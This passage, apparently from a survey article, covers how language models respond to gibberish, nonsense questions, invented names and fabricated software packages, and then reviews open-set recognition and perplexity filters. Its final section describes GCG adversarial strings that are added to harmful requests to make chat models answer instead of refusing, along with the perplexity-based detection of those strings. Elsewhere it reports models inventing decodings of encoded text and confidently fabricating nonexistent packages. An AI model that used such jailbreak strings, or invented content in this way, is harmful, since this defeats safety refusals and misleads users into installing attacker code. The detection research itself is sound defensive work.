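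When the targets were random tokens, fewer than 3% of searches succeeded. The method is therefore good at eliciting sentences a model might plausibly write, but it can't reliably elicit arbitrary text. Fooling an image classifier is easier because the search only has to make one label from a fixed set score highest, whereas a 20-token sentence requires 20 particular tokens to score highest in turn.

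The gibberish could also produce high confidence in the wording of the reply. For LLaMA 2 7B, the Wikipedia sentences had an average surprisal of 0.60 per token after the gibberish (a typical token probability of 55%) and 1.9 after a plain request to repeat the sentence (15%). Vicuna-7B showed the opposite pattern, with 77% after gibberish and 91% after the plain request. LLaMA 2's probability after the plain request may be low because chat models often begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here it is", which makes the first word of the target improbable.

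The searched prompts were about as improbable as random tokens, but they put the model in a different internal state. Cherepanova and Zou took LLaMA 2 7B's final hidden state at the last token of each prompt and plotted these vectors in two dimensions, with similar vectors close together. Successful searched prompts, random tokens and natural prompts formed separate clusters. The natural prompts all used the same request to repeat a sentence, so their cluster partly reflects a shared format. The gap between searched prompts and random tokens is more informative, although punctuation may explain part of that gap, since most of LLaMA 2's searched prompts contained it.

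The successful prompts were fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke over 70% of them, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing the punctuation broke 97% of the prompts for LLaMA 2. By contrast, image classifiers often stayed confident about fooling images after researchers deleted some of the repeated motifs. If almost any small change stops a prompt from working, a user is very unlikely to type a working one by accident.

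A prompt found by search does not need to be unreadable to have unexpected effects. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for readable instructions that had nothing to do with the questions that followed. With the best ones, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy on seven tests, compared with 68.0% with instructions that another program had optimised for each test.

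### Unreadable text that keeps its meaning

A confident answer to gibberish has some basis if the gibberish contains information. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) produced text that looks like noise but that models can answer questions about. They started with a normal passage, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. They then ran a search that replaced tokens one at a time so that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could more easily reconstruct the original passage.

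The researchers gave the results to five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, along with questions in plain English. One set of passages described things that do not exist, so the models could not answer from memory. The other was 100 easy mathematics problems.

| Form of the passage | Facts about invented things | Easy mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
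| Text after the search | 80% | 54% |

*Average accuracy of the five models, from Duan and colleagues.*

On the text the search produced, the models recovered 82.0% of their normal accuracy on invented facts and 61.6% on mathematics, compared with 55% and 30% on the shuffled text it started from. The gain carried over to models not used in the search, so it was not due only to a quirk of one network.

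Much of the strings' meaning probably comes from ordinary words. A problem about counting the arms of starfish became a string of code fragments and broken words, but it still contained "seastar", "collected", "arms" and the number 14. Removing a word from the original passage also tended to change Llama-3-8B's final hidden state more than removing an added token. When Duan and colleagues started without the original words and barred the search from using them, performance was much worse. Their strings therefore resemble badly damaged English more than a separate language that only models can read.

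A training experiment supports the view that the strings carry usable information. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers. On a broad set of tests, the model scored 76.0% after training on normal instructions, 74.8% after training on unreadable versions of them, and 62.7% after training with random tokens in their place. The scores for Llama-3-8B were closer together, at 55.7%, 54.7% and 49.9%.

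Duan and colleagues' strings contain many words of the passage that the questions are about, so an answer about the starfish comes mostly from the string itself. Cherepanova and Zou's prompts, which made a model write a chosen sentence, shared only about two of their 20 tokens with that sentence, and the number shared had no significant relation to success. Some of the prompts did contain hints, such as "wiki" in prompts for Wikipedia sentences, but the sentence about the footballer came largely from the search for a prompt that would produce it.

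### Encoded and noisy text

Base64 text has a definite meaning, so it is easy to check whether a model has decoded it correctly. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, asked five small models released between 2023 and 2025 to decode such text and follow the instructions inside. The models often replied that they had decoded the message, then carried out an unrelated request. Mistral 7B produced a recipe for tomato sauce, directions for folding a paper aeroplane and the opening of *Hamlet* in separate replies. Gemma 3 4B planned a pineapple-themed birthday party.

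A user who could not read Base64 would get no warning from the tone of these replies. The prompt may have encouraged the invented decodings, because it described the text as containing instructions to follow. Maddula does not report a separate rate for invented decodings. All the hidden requests were harmful, so the study does not show how often ordinary encoded messages lead to invented decodings.

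Models often handle noise better when it is mixed into otherwise readable text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark in school mathematics problems. With one invisible character after each letter, the model receives the word "the" as six tokens, three of which are noise.

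| Model | Clean text | One added character | Three added characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |

*Share of problems solved, from Zhuo and colleagues.*

DeepSeek-Reasoner could evidently read most of the text even when noise characters outnumbered the original ones three to one. Larger models within a family handled the noise better than smaller ones, while Llama 3 models could hardly handle it. The type of noise also mattered. Adding a visible "A" after each character cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2%, because the tokenizer often merged the added letters with their neighbours. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, this unusually large drop disappeared. They did not test ordinary misspelling, in which a writer replaces or omits letters.

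Zhuo and colleagues also checked whether Qwen3-30B wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it. With reasoning switched off and one added character, 22.4% of its replies contained a correct version, and 93% of those reached the right answer. Another 44.9% contained a version with errors or missing important information, and 28% of those reached the right answer, slightly below the 33% for replies with no rewriting. These faulty versions are a milder form of the invented decodings, since the model confidently solves a different problem from the one it received.

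Such errors were much less common when the prompt included one example of how to clean up a problem. The share of correct versions rose to 87.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. Many of the original failures were therefore not due to an inability to read the text.

### Fluent nonsense

BullshitBench tests models on questions in which every word is readable but the question makes no sense. Its second version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, which combine real technical terms in meaningless ways. One example, quoted by the website AI Productivity, asks how much of a change in a company's quarterly earnings is due to the font weight of its invoices and how much to the colours of its financial dashboards.

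Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense. Arena, a website that compares AI models, reports results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
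| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

*From Arena.*

The list omits GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so it no longer shows which company's models do best, but it does show how much models of similar age can differ. Size explains only part of the difference, since DeepSeek V3.2 has more parameters than Qwen 3.5 and did far worse. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 objected to 43% of the questions, and the Claude models released from late 2025 onwards did much better. Arena concludes that developers can train this ability, which fits the idea that training determines a model's default reply. The results do not show what changed in Claude's training.

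More reasoning did not reliably help. In several model families, turning reasoning on lowered the rate of clear pushback. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra effort to construct an answer rather than question the premise.

The scores have two weaknesses. The top-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also one of the three judges, and the judges agree only about 80% of the time. All 100 questions are also nonsense, so a model could score 100% by objecting to every question it receives, even if it couldn't tell sensible questions from nonsense.

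### Names of things that do not exist

A readable question can still ask about something that doesn't exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 plausible names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only names that never appeared in a collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They then asked 21 models about these names and counted every reply as a hallucination unless the model abstained.

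The wording of the question made a large difference. "What does it mean?" and "Where was it discovered?" presuppose that the term exists, while "Does this term exist?" does not.

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means | Asked about a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 15.8% |
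| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.3% |

*Share of replies that did not abstain, for invented technical terms, from Jung and Gonen.*

GPT-OSS-20B almost always abstained when asked whether a term existed, yet it usually named a place when the question assumed the term was real. The model could therefore distinguish many of the invented terms from real ones, but its answers to other questions did not reflect this.

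Some of the replies counted as hallucinations may be reasonable guesses. The list includes "levamisole dermatitis", which a doctor could take to mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, but a model that gave this explanation would count as hallucinating. Questions about made-up places avoid most of this problem because a model has no similar basis for a reasonable guess.

Abstaining also has drawbacks. The models that abstained most on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B, tended to abstain more on real and common ones too. Jung and Gonen also read 64 abstentions and found that 17% contained false statements about related subjects.

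Larger models were not consistently better. Qwen3-32B made up more answers than Qwen3-14B, and Llama 3 70B made up more than Llama 3 8B. Reasoning models did worse than most others, but GPT-OSS-20B improved with a larger reasoning budget, so longer reasoning is not harmful in itself. Jung and Gonen also cite results from AbstentionBench, a test with many kinds of unanswerable question, where training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

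Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open models impossible requests, such as using a software package that does not exist. When asked how to use "dotenv-vault-lite", DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if the package existed. Such answers can create a security problem, because an attacker who registers an invented package name can get their own code onto the computer of anyone who follows the instructions.

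| What is wrong with the request | Share of replies with fabricated content |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent JavaScript (npm) package | 94% |
| Nonexistent Rust package | 87% |
| Nonexistent Python module | 63% |
| Nonexistent Java component | 33% |
| Misspelt name of a real package | 14% |

*Averages over 17 models, from Dasu and colleagues.*

About two thirds of the fabricated replies in the study carried no warning. In another 19%, the model mentioned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Models fabricated more often when the user presented the task as routine. The rate was 64% when the user wanted an example for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. The models could handle programming questions, since 95% of their replies to similar but solvable requests were correct and only one in 1,547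 was an unnecessary refusal.

### Comparing noise with plausible nonsense

Plausible input now appears to mislead models more often than noise does, although no study here tests both on the same scale. GPT-OSS-20B gave runaway replies to only 1.8% of the random strings from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary, but in Dasu and colleagues' tests it fabricated content for 79% of the requests that involved a plausible but nonexistent package or feature. GPT-5.4 gave runaway replies to 1.3% of random strings but clearly objected to only 48% of the questions in BullshitBench.

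These figures measure different failures. A short reply to a random string can still invent a meaning, and Eshra and colleagues' length threshold would miss it. Their printed examples suggest that models often call such strings unreadable, but the examples come from the longest or most repetitive replies, so they are weak evidence about typical ones.

Dasu and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they measured fabrication the same way for visible and invisible flaws. Models were almost seven times as likely to fabricate an answer about a nonexistent npm package as about a misspelt real one. However, a model can easily give a useful answer about a misspelt package, because the name resembles the correct one. A nonexistent package has no correct name to infer, and to reject it the model has to know that nobody has published anything under that name.

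That requirement may explain why larger models improve unevenly. On tasks that are impossible in theory, such as meeting two contradictory requirements, the fabrication rate fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those with 80 billion or more. For nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can find a contradiction by reasoning about the request, but reasoning about a well-formed name won't reveal whether it exists, whereas looking it up would. Jung and Gonen observed that commercial chatbots often abstain correctly after searching the web for an invented name and finding nothing.

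## Open-set recognition and confidence thresholds

A classifier can reject an unfamiliar input only if "none of these" is among its possible answers. *Open-set recognition* is classification in which the system can either assign an input to a known class or reject it as unknown. In *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026) list three kinds of error such a system can make: accepting an unknown input, rejecting a known one, and accepting a known input under the wrong label. Anomaly detection is a simpler task because it only separates normal inputs from abnormal ones, without assigning the normal ones to classes.

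### Open space risk

An ordinary classifier gives labels even in vast regions that contain no training examples. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, credit Scheirer and colleagues with the first formal measure of this problem. For a class such as "dog", the *open space risk* is

R = (space labelled "dog" that is far from any training dog) / (all space labelled "dog")

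Suppose a single number describes each picture, and the training dogs all lie between 4 and 6. If the range ends at 103, a classifier that labels everything above 3 as a dog covers 100 units. Only 2 of those units contain training dogs, so the risk is 0.98, and it approaches 1 as the range grows. A classifier that labels only pictures between 3.5 and 6.5 as dogs has a risk of 0.33. Scheirer and colleagues proposed choosing a classifier that keeps both this risk and the errors on training data low.

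Raising the confidence threshold does not solve the problem. It might move the lower limit of the "dog" region from 3 to 4, but the region would still have no upper limit, and the risk up to 103 would still be 0.98. Mahdavi and Carvalho point out that older classifiers with a reject option were designed to handle ambiguous inputs. They refuse inputs near the boundary between two classes, but can still confidently label an unknown object far from that boundary.

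### Softmax and energy thresholds

The simplest detector nevertheless uses confidence. It rejects an input if the highest softmax probability is below a chosen threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this baseline on images of noise.

Softmax discards the overall level of the scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it. For a classifier with scores s₁ to s_K, the *energy* is

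E = −log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^s_K)

Low energy suggests a familiar input, so the detector rejects inputs with energy above a threshold. If a classifier gives a picture scores of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse, the exponentials of the scores add up to 11.11, so the energy is −log 11.11, or −2.41. Softmax turns these scores into 67% confidence in "dog". A second picture with scores of −8, −9 and −10 gets the same confidence, but its energy is 7.59. An energy threshold of 0 accepts the first picture and rejects the second, which no threshold on softmax confidence can do.

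The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the top score. Familiar pictures tend to have lower energy and a higher top score than unfamiliar ones, so adding the two partly cancels the difference that a detector needs. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a top probability of 1.0 for a photograph like those in its training data and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

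The average gain was smaller than this example suggests. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, the softmax score accepted 51.0% of the pictures from six other datasets, and the energy score accepted 33.0%. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. On pictures of textures, the closest of the six sets to images with no object, AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Training the network to give high energy to a large collection of unrelated web pictures reduced the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted to 3.3%.

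Ordinary training rewards high probabilities for the right labels, which doesn't directly require familiar pictures to have low energy. Adding ten to every score changes the energy without changing any probability. An energy threshold can also accept inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. In the small cat-and-dog network whose confidence approached 1 as its input grew, multiplying the starting input by 20 lowers the energy from −1.47 to −10.00, so the detector would rate an input far from any training example as more familiar than the starting input.

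### How OpenMax works

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed a replacement for the softmax layer with fooling images in mind. Their method, OpenMax, compares the whole pattern of scores with the pattern that is usual for a class. They applied it to AlexNet, which has 1,000 classes, without retraining the network:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and keep those it classifies correctly. For each class, average the lists of 1,000 scores that its pictures produce. The result is the class's *mean activation vector*.
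2. Measure how far each of these pictures is from the mean of its own class. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard statistical model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances in each class.
3. For a new picture, take the ten classes with the highest scores. For each of them, use the Weibull distribution to convert the picture's distance from the class mean into a number w. It is near 0 for a typical distance and near 1 for a distance that almost no training picture reached.
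4. Multiply each of the ten scores by 1 − rw. The rank weight r is 0.9 for the top class, 0.8 for the next, and so on down to 0 for the tenth.
5. Add up the amounts that step 4 removed from the scores. The total is the score of a new class, "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to all 1,001 scores. Reject the picture if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Step 4 uses w, following the paper's written description. The formula printed in the paper has 1 − w instead, which would penalise typical pictures.

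Suppose a classifier distinguishes dogs, cats and horses. Real dogs look somewhat like cats, so the mean activation vector for "dog" might be 10 for dog, 5 for cat and 0 for horse. One picture shows a typical dog and has exactly these scores. The other is a fooling image, produced by a search that raised only the dog score.

| | Real dog | Fooling image |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for dog, cat, horse | 10, 5, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |
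| Softmax confidence in "dog" | 99.3% | 99.99% |
| Energy | −10.01 | −10.00 |
| Distance from the "dog" mean | 0 | 5 |
| w for "dog" (assumed) | 0 | 0.99 |
| Revised scores for dog, cat, horse, unknown | 10, 1, 0, 4 | 1.09, 0, 0, 8.91 |
| OpenMax answer | Dog (99.7%) | Unknown (99.9%) |

*The cat score of the real dog falls from 5 to 1 because the picture is far from the "cat" mean, with w = 1.*

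Softmax assigns slightly higher confidence to the fooling image, and the energy scores of the two images are nearly the same. OpenMax rejects the fooling image because dogs usually bear some resemblance to cats, and this one bears none.

### What OpenMax caught and missed

Bendale and Boult tested the method on 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 were normal ImageNet images, 15,000 showed objects from 360 categories that AlexNet had not learned, and 15,000 were fooling images from the 2014 experiments. They measured performance with the F-measure, 2T / (2T + W + A), where T is the number of normal images labeled correctly, W is the number labeled incorrectly, and A is the number of unknown and fooling images that the system accepted.

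AlexNet labelled about 57.1% of normal pictures correctly, so without a way to reject pictures its F-measure would be about 0.53. OpenMax reached 0.595, which Bendale and Boult report was about 4.3% better than the best softmax threshold and 12.3% better than the unmodified network. Most of the improvement therefore came from being able to reject pictures at all, and OpenMax's more elaborate method added less.

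The example shows why OpenMax did very well on the fooling images. A photo of a real hammerhead shark also raises the scores of other sharks, whales and large fish. The search that produced the fooling images rewarded only a high probability for one class, whatever the other scores were. It could even succeed by lowering them, since that also raises the top probability. To get past OpenMax, a picture needs a high score for one class and plausible scores for the other 999.

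The fooling images predate OpenMax and were designed only to fool softmax, but a new search could look for images that fool OpenMax. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) cites a later analysis in which OpenMax resisted traditional attacks better than softmax but was equally vulnerable to attacks that work directly on a network's internal representations. The 2015 result therefore shows only that OpenMax can detect fooling images made for softmax.

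Some unknown objects also got through. A shark of an unfamiliar species produces much the same scores as a familiar one, and a small object can produce a roughly normal pattern of scores at a low overall level. OpenMax therefore still needs a confidence threshold in its last step. It rejected an adversarial photograph of a hammerhead, altered so that AlexNet classified it as a scuba diver. But Bendale and Boult expect it to miss a hammerhead altered to be classified as a great white shark, because the two classes have similar mean scores. They did not measure how often either kind of attack would succeed.

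OpenMax also rejected some valid pictures, especially those with several objects. One showed a lizard with a jeep, and its scores matched neither class well. Fitting the Weibull distribution to more than 20 distances caught more unknown and fooling images but also rejected more normal ones.

Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, but they measure distance between lists of scores rather than between pictures. A picture of static could be far from every photograph and still produce scores close to the mean for "baseball", and OpenMax would then accept it. Their test included no random noise, so it does not show how often OpenMax accepts such pictures.

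### Text with a fixed set of labels

These methods transfer most naturally to text classifiers. An important application is *intent classification*, which means deciding what a user wants, such as checking a balance or booking a flight. A banking assistant should reject a question about the weather rather than match it to the nearest banking service. The standard test, CLINC150, has 150 intents from ten areas of life, plus requests that match none of them.

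A plain confidence threshold had mixed results on text even with the small classifiers of 2016. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the confidence of a classifier trained on film reviews distinguished them from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. When a classifier trained on fifteen newsgroup topics was tested on posts from five unfamiliar ones, the AUROC fell to 0.75. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspapers, confidence barely separated blog posts from news, with an AUROC of 0.61.

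*DOC* (2017) replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. It converts each score s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and rejects the text if every class's probability is below that class's threshold. The probabilities don't have to add up to one, so they can all be low. With the scores −8, −9 and −10, softmax gives the top class 67%, while this formula gives it 0.03%. In training, each example of one class is also a counterexample for all the others, which gives each class a boundary against at least some unfamiliar text.

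*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) compared these methods with newer ones on three collections of short texts. The researchers left some intents or topics out of the training data and measured how well each method rejected texts that belonged to them. The figures below are F-measures for the "unknown" answer, which are high only if a method identifies most unknown texts and rejects few known ones.

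| Method | CLINC150 | Stack Overflow (programming questions) | Banking77 (banking requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 63.7 | 26.9 | 46.3 |
| OpenMax | 82.2 | 46.1 | 55.0 |
| DOC | 87.5 | 71.2 | 72.7 |
| DA-ADB (one learned boundary per class) | 90.1 | 88.9 | 79.9 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 92.0 | 89.7 | 88.2 |

*Half of the classes were known in training. From Xu and colleagues.*

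The order is the same on all three datasets, and the methods at the bottom draw a closed boundary around the known classes. Xu and colleagues' method turns each text into a vector with a small, ready-made language model. It splits each intent's examples into two clusters and draws a boundary around each, with a radius equal to the average distance from the centre plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Any text outside all the boundaries counts as unknown. This limits open space much as OpenMax does, but allows for two typical ways of expressing the same intent.

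With three quarters of the CLINC150 intents known, the new method scored slightly higher than DA-ADB on unknown requests (87.1 compared with 86.0) but much lower on known intents (an average F-measure of 66.3 compared with 88.4). Xu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the separate models that label the accepted requests, which another system could replace. They used some out-of-scope examples to choose the width of the boundaries, so the method was tuned partly on the kind of text it was supposed to reject.

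A boundary can also exclude valid requests. Erlygin and Zaytsev note that slang, noise or unusual phrasing can move a request far from the centre of its class, and the system may then reject it with great certainty. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, tried to identify such mistakes after the system had decided. They ranked decisions by estimated risk and measured how much removing the riskiest ones improved the results. The scale runs from 0, which is no better than random removal, to 1, which is perfect.

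When the system was set to wrongly accept 10% of unknown requests, their method scored 0.71 on CLINC150, only slightly better than the 0.68 for the highest class probability. On questions from Yahoo Answers, where nearly all the mistakes were valid questions that the system had rejected, their method scored 0.66 and the highest class probability scored 0.24. An earlier method by the same group scored 0.77 on Yahoo Answers. How well the highest class probability identifies mistakes can therefore vary widely between datasets.

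The unknown texts in these tests are out of scope but readable, like a question about the weather sent to a bank. The results therefore do not show how well the methods would reject random tokens or word salad. Such gibberish is not necessarily easier to catch, since a softmax threshold missed many of the scrambled sentences given to RoBERTa.

### Why free text generation is different

A language model also ends in a softmax layer, with one output for each of the, say, 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but these tokens are not classes of input. Pictures of sharks resemble one another, so their average score pattern is a useful standard for judging new pictures of sharks. The prompts after which "the" is a good next token include recipes, court rulings and love letters, so an average over all of them would not describe a typical input. An "unknown" class has no obvious equivalent either, because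 the problem with gibberish is not that its correct next token is missing from the vocabulary.

A clear prompt also often produces a low top probability. A story that begins "The stranger's name was" could continue with hundreds of names, and if 500 first tokens are equally likely, the top probability is 0.2%. Gibberish that repeats itself can produce a high top probability, because the model can copy the earlier repetitions.

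Energy can also be misleading when the vocabulary is large. If all 128,000 tokens have a score of 0, the model has no preference, and the energy is −log 128,000, or −11.8. If one token scores 10 and all the others −10, the model is almost certain, and the energy is −10.0. Lower energy is supposed to indicate more familiar input, but the completely uncertain case has the lower energy here because so many small terms add up.

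In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both scores on LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 text generator, without training it for any of the tasks. In each test, they defined one kind of text as normal and measured how well the scores separated it from other readable text.

| Normal text | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy | Normal texts rejected when softmax catches 95% of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.64 | 0.56 | 94% |
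| Newsgroup posts | 0.80 | 0.71 | 67% |
| CLINC150 banking requests | 0.89 | 0.89 | 50% |
| CLINC150 travel requests | 0.91 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Half of the Banking77 intents | 0.47 | 0.42 | 97% |

*From Li and colleagues.*

Even at the best AUROC in the softmax column, 0.91, a threshold would have to reject two in five valid travel requests to catch 95% of the others. On Banking77, both scores did worse than guessing, while a detector that used the model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.96, so the hidden states contained information about the boundary that the output probabilities did not show.

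### Next-token prediction as classification

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two out-of-distribution scores to text generation. They treated each next-token prediction as a classification and asked whether the scores could reveal wrong answers rather than unfamiliar input. Both scores use the hidden state at the model's last layer.

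One score measures how closely the direction of the hidden state matches the output vector of the top token. The other measures how far the hidden state would have to move before a different token ranked first. This distance is at least the gap between the two tokens' scores divided by the length of the difference between their output vectors. If the top token leads by 2 points, the hidden state must move by at least 0.5 when the output vectors are 4 units apart, and by at least 2 when they are 1 unit apart. The method averages these distances over many alternative tokens, adjusts for the length of the hidden state, and averages the results over the reply. A low average indicates that the model was often close to choosing a different token.

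The original image methods need the average hidden state over the training data, which is impractical to compute for a language model, so the researchers replaced it with the point at which the scores of all the tokens are as equal as possible. For the Llama model they tested, this point is the zero vector. They also limited the comparison to the most likely alternatives, because thousands of irrelevant tokens could obscure the useful distances. This limit made little difference on commonsense questions, where the AUROC was 0.692 with 1,000 alternatives and 0.682 with the whole vocabulary.

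| Model and score | Commonsense questions | School mathematics | Multiple-choice mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity of the reply | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, distance to other tokens | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, perplexity of the reply | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, distance to other tokens | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

*AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones, from Liu, Pourreza and colleagues.*

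The distance score was consistently better than perplexity and added only about 2% to the time per token. It is still a weak detector, because the wrong answer looked more certain than the right one in more than a fifth of comparisons. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues report that its advantage over perplexity can shrink when answers are a few tokens long.

All the questions in these experiments were meaningful, so the results concern faulty reasoning, not meaningless input. The scores may also be poorly suited to detecting gibberish. A model that replies "Your message seems to be scrambled" may be far from choosing any other token at most steps, and the score would correctly rate that reply as certain. A model that invents a meaning and writes a fluent essay about it could score equally high. The score is also averaged over the whole reply, so it is available only after the model has finished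 writing, too late to prevent the reply.

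## Flagging input by how improbable the text is

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can estimate how probable its own input is. It should assign a very low probability to random tokens, so a filter that measures improbability might catch them before the model starts its reply.

### How a perplexity filter works

The filter runs the message through a language model, either the chatbot itself or a smaller one, and records the surprisal of every token. It flags the message if the average surprisal, which is the logarithm of the message's perplexity, is above a threshold.

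Suppose a filter flags messages whose average surprisal per token is above 6, and a message has 80 tokens of normal English with a surprisal of 3 each, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish at 11 each. The average is (80 × 3 + 20 × 11) / 100 = 4.6, so the message passes. Adding more normal text would lower the average further.

A windowed filter avoids this dilution. It divides the message into pieces of, say, ten tokens and applies the threshold to the piece with the highest average. However, a short stretch of unusual but valid text can cause a false alarm.

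| Message | Average over the whole message | Highest average over ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80 normal tokens, 20 of gibberish | 4.6 | 11 |
| 980 normal tokens, 20 of gibberish | 3.2 | 11 |
| 90 normal tokens, a serial number of 10 tokens with a surprisal of 7 each | 3.4 | 7 |

With a threshold of 6, the whole-message filter accepts all three messages, and the windowed filter flags all three, including the valid one.

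### Random, optimised and natural prompts

Cherepanova and Zou measured how improbable three kinds of prompt were under LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The average scores, where higher means more improbable, were 11.56 for random tokens, 11.73 for optimised gibberish and 4.10 for natural prompts.

The paper labels these figures as perplexities, but they must be average surprisals in nats, which use natural logarithms. When every token is equally likely to come next, a model's average surprisal is lowest when it gives them all the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an average surprisal of 0.69 nats, while 0.9 and 0.1 give (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.20 nats. On random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, no model can average less than log 32,000, which is 10.37 nats or 14.97 bits. A figure of 11.56 is possible in nats but too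 low for bits. It is also too low for a perplexity, because that would mean an average surprisal of only 2.45 nats.

LLaMA-2's average loss on random tokens was 1.19 nats higher than if it had assigned every token the same probability. The model still assigned higher probabilities to some tokens than others, which made its predictions worse. It typically gave the token that came next about 30% of the probability that an even guess would have given it.

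The excess does not measure the model's confidence in its top token. It would be about 1.2 nats if the model assigned one token a probability of 70% at every position and spread the rest evenly. It would be about the same if the model assigned each token in half the vocabulary a probability 41 times lower than each token in the other half. No token would then have a probability above one in 16,000.

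The gap of 0.17 between optimised gibberish and random tokens is small compared with the standard deviations within each group, which were 0.60 and 0.86. A perplexity filter therefore cannot separate the two, even though optimised gibberish can make the model write a chosen sentence and random tokens almost never do. Natural prompts are easy to separate from both, but their shared format made them less varied than real messages.

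*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that perplexity is the optimal statistic for telling normal text from strings of random tokens, when those are the only two possibilities. A random draw gives every 20-token string the same probability, (1/32,000)²⁰, so only the language model's estimate can favour one source over the other. With LLaMA-2's averages, a 20-token natural prompt is about 10⁵⁴ times more probable under the model than under a random draw, while a random string is about 20 billion times less probable. Perplexity's optimality does not extend to other kinds of strange text.

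### The first tests, in 2023

Early tests of perplexity filters used strings that an attacker adds to a harmful request to make a chat model answer instead of refusing. The strings came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that repeatedly replaces one token with another that makes the desired reply more probable. Cherepanova and Zou later used GCG for their own prompts.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 requests from this search. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The researchers compared these attacks with about 175,000 normal prompts, some of which had perplexities ten times higher. High perplexity was common for short phrases, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

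Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by training a small classifier on both perplexity and length. The attacks were fairly long because each contained a full request and an added string, while many normal prompts with extreme perplexity were very short. The classifier's F2 score, which gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000. It missed 4 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but it missed all 23 attacks that people had written, because their perplexity was similar to that of normal text.

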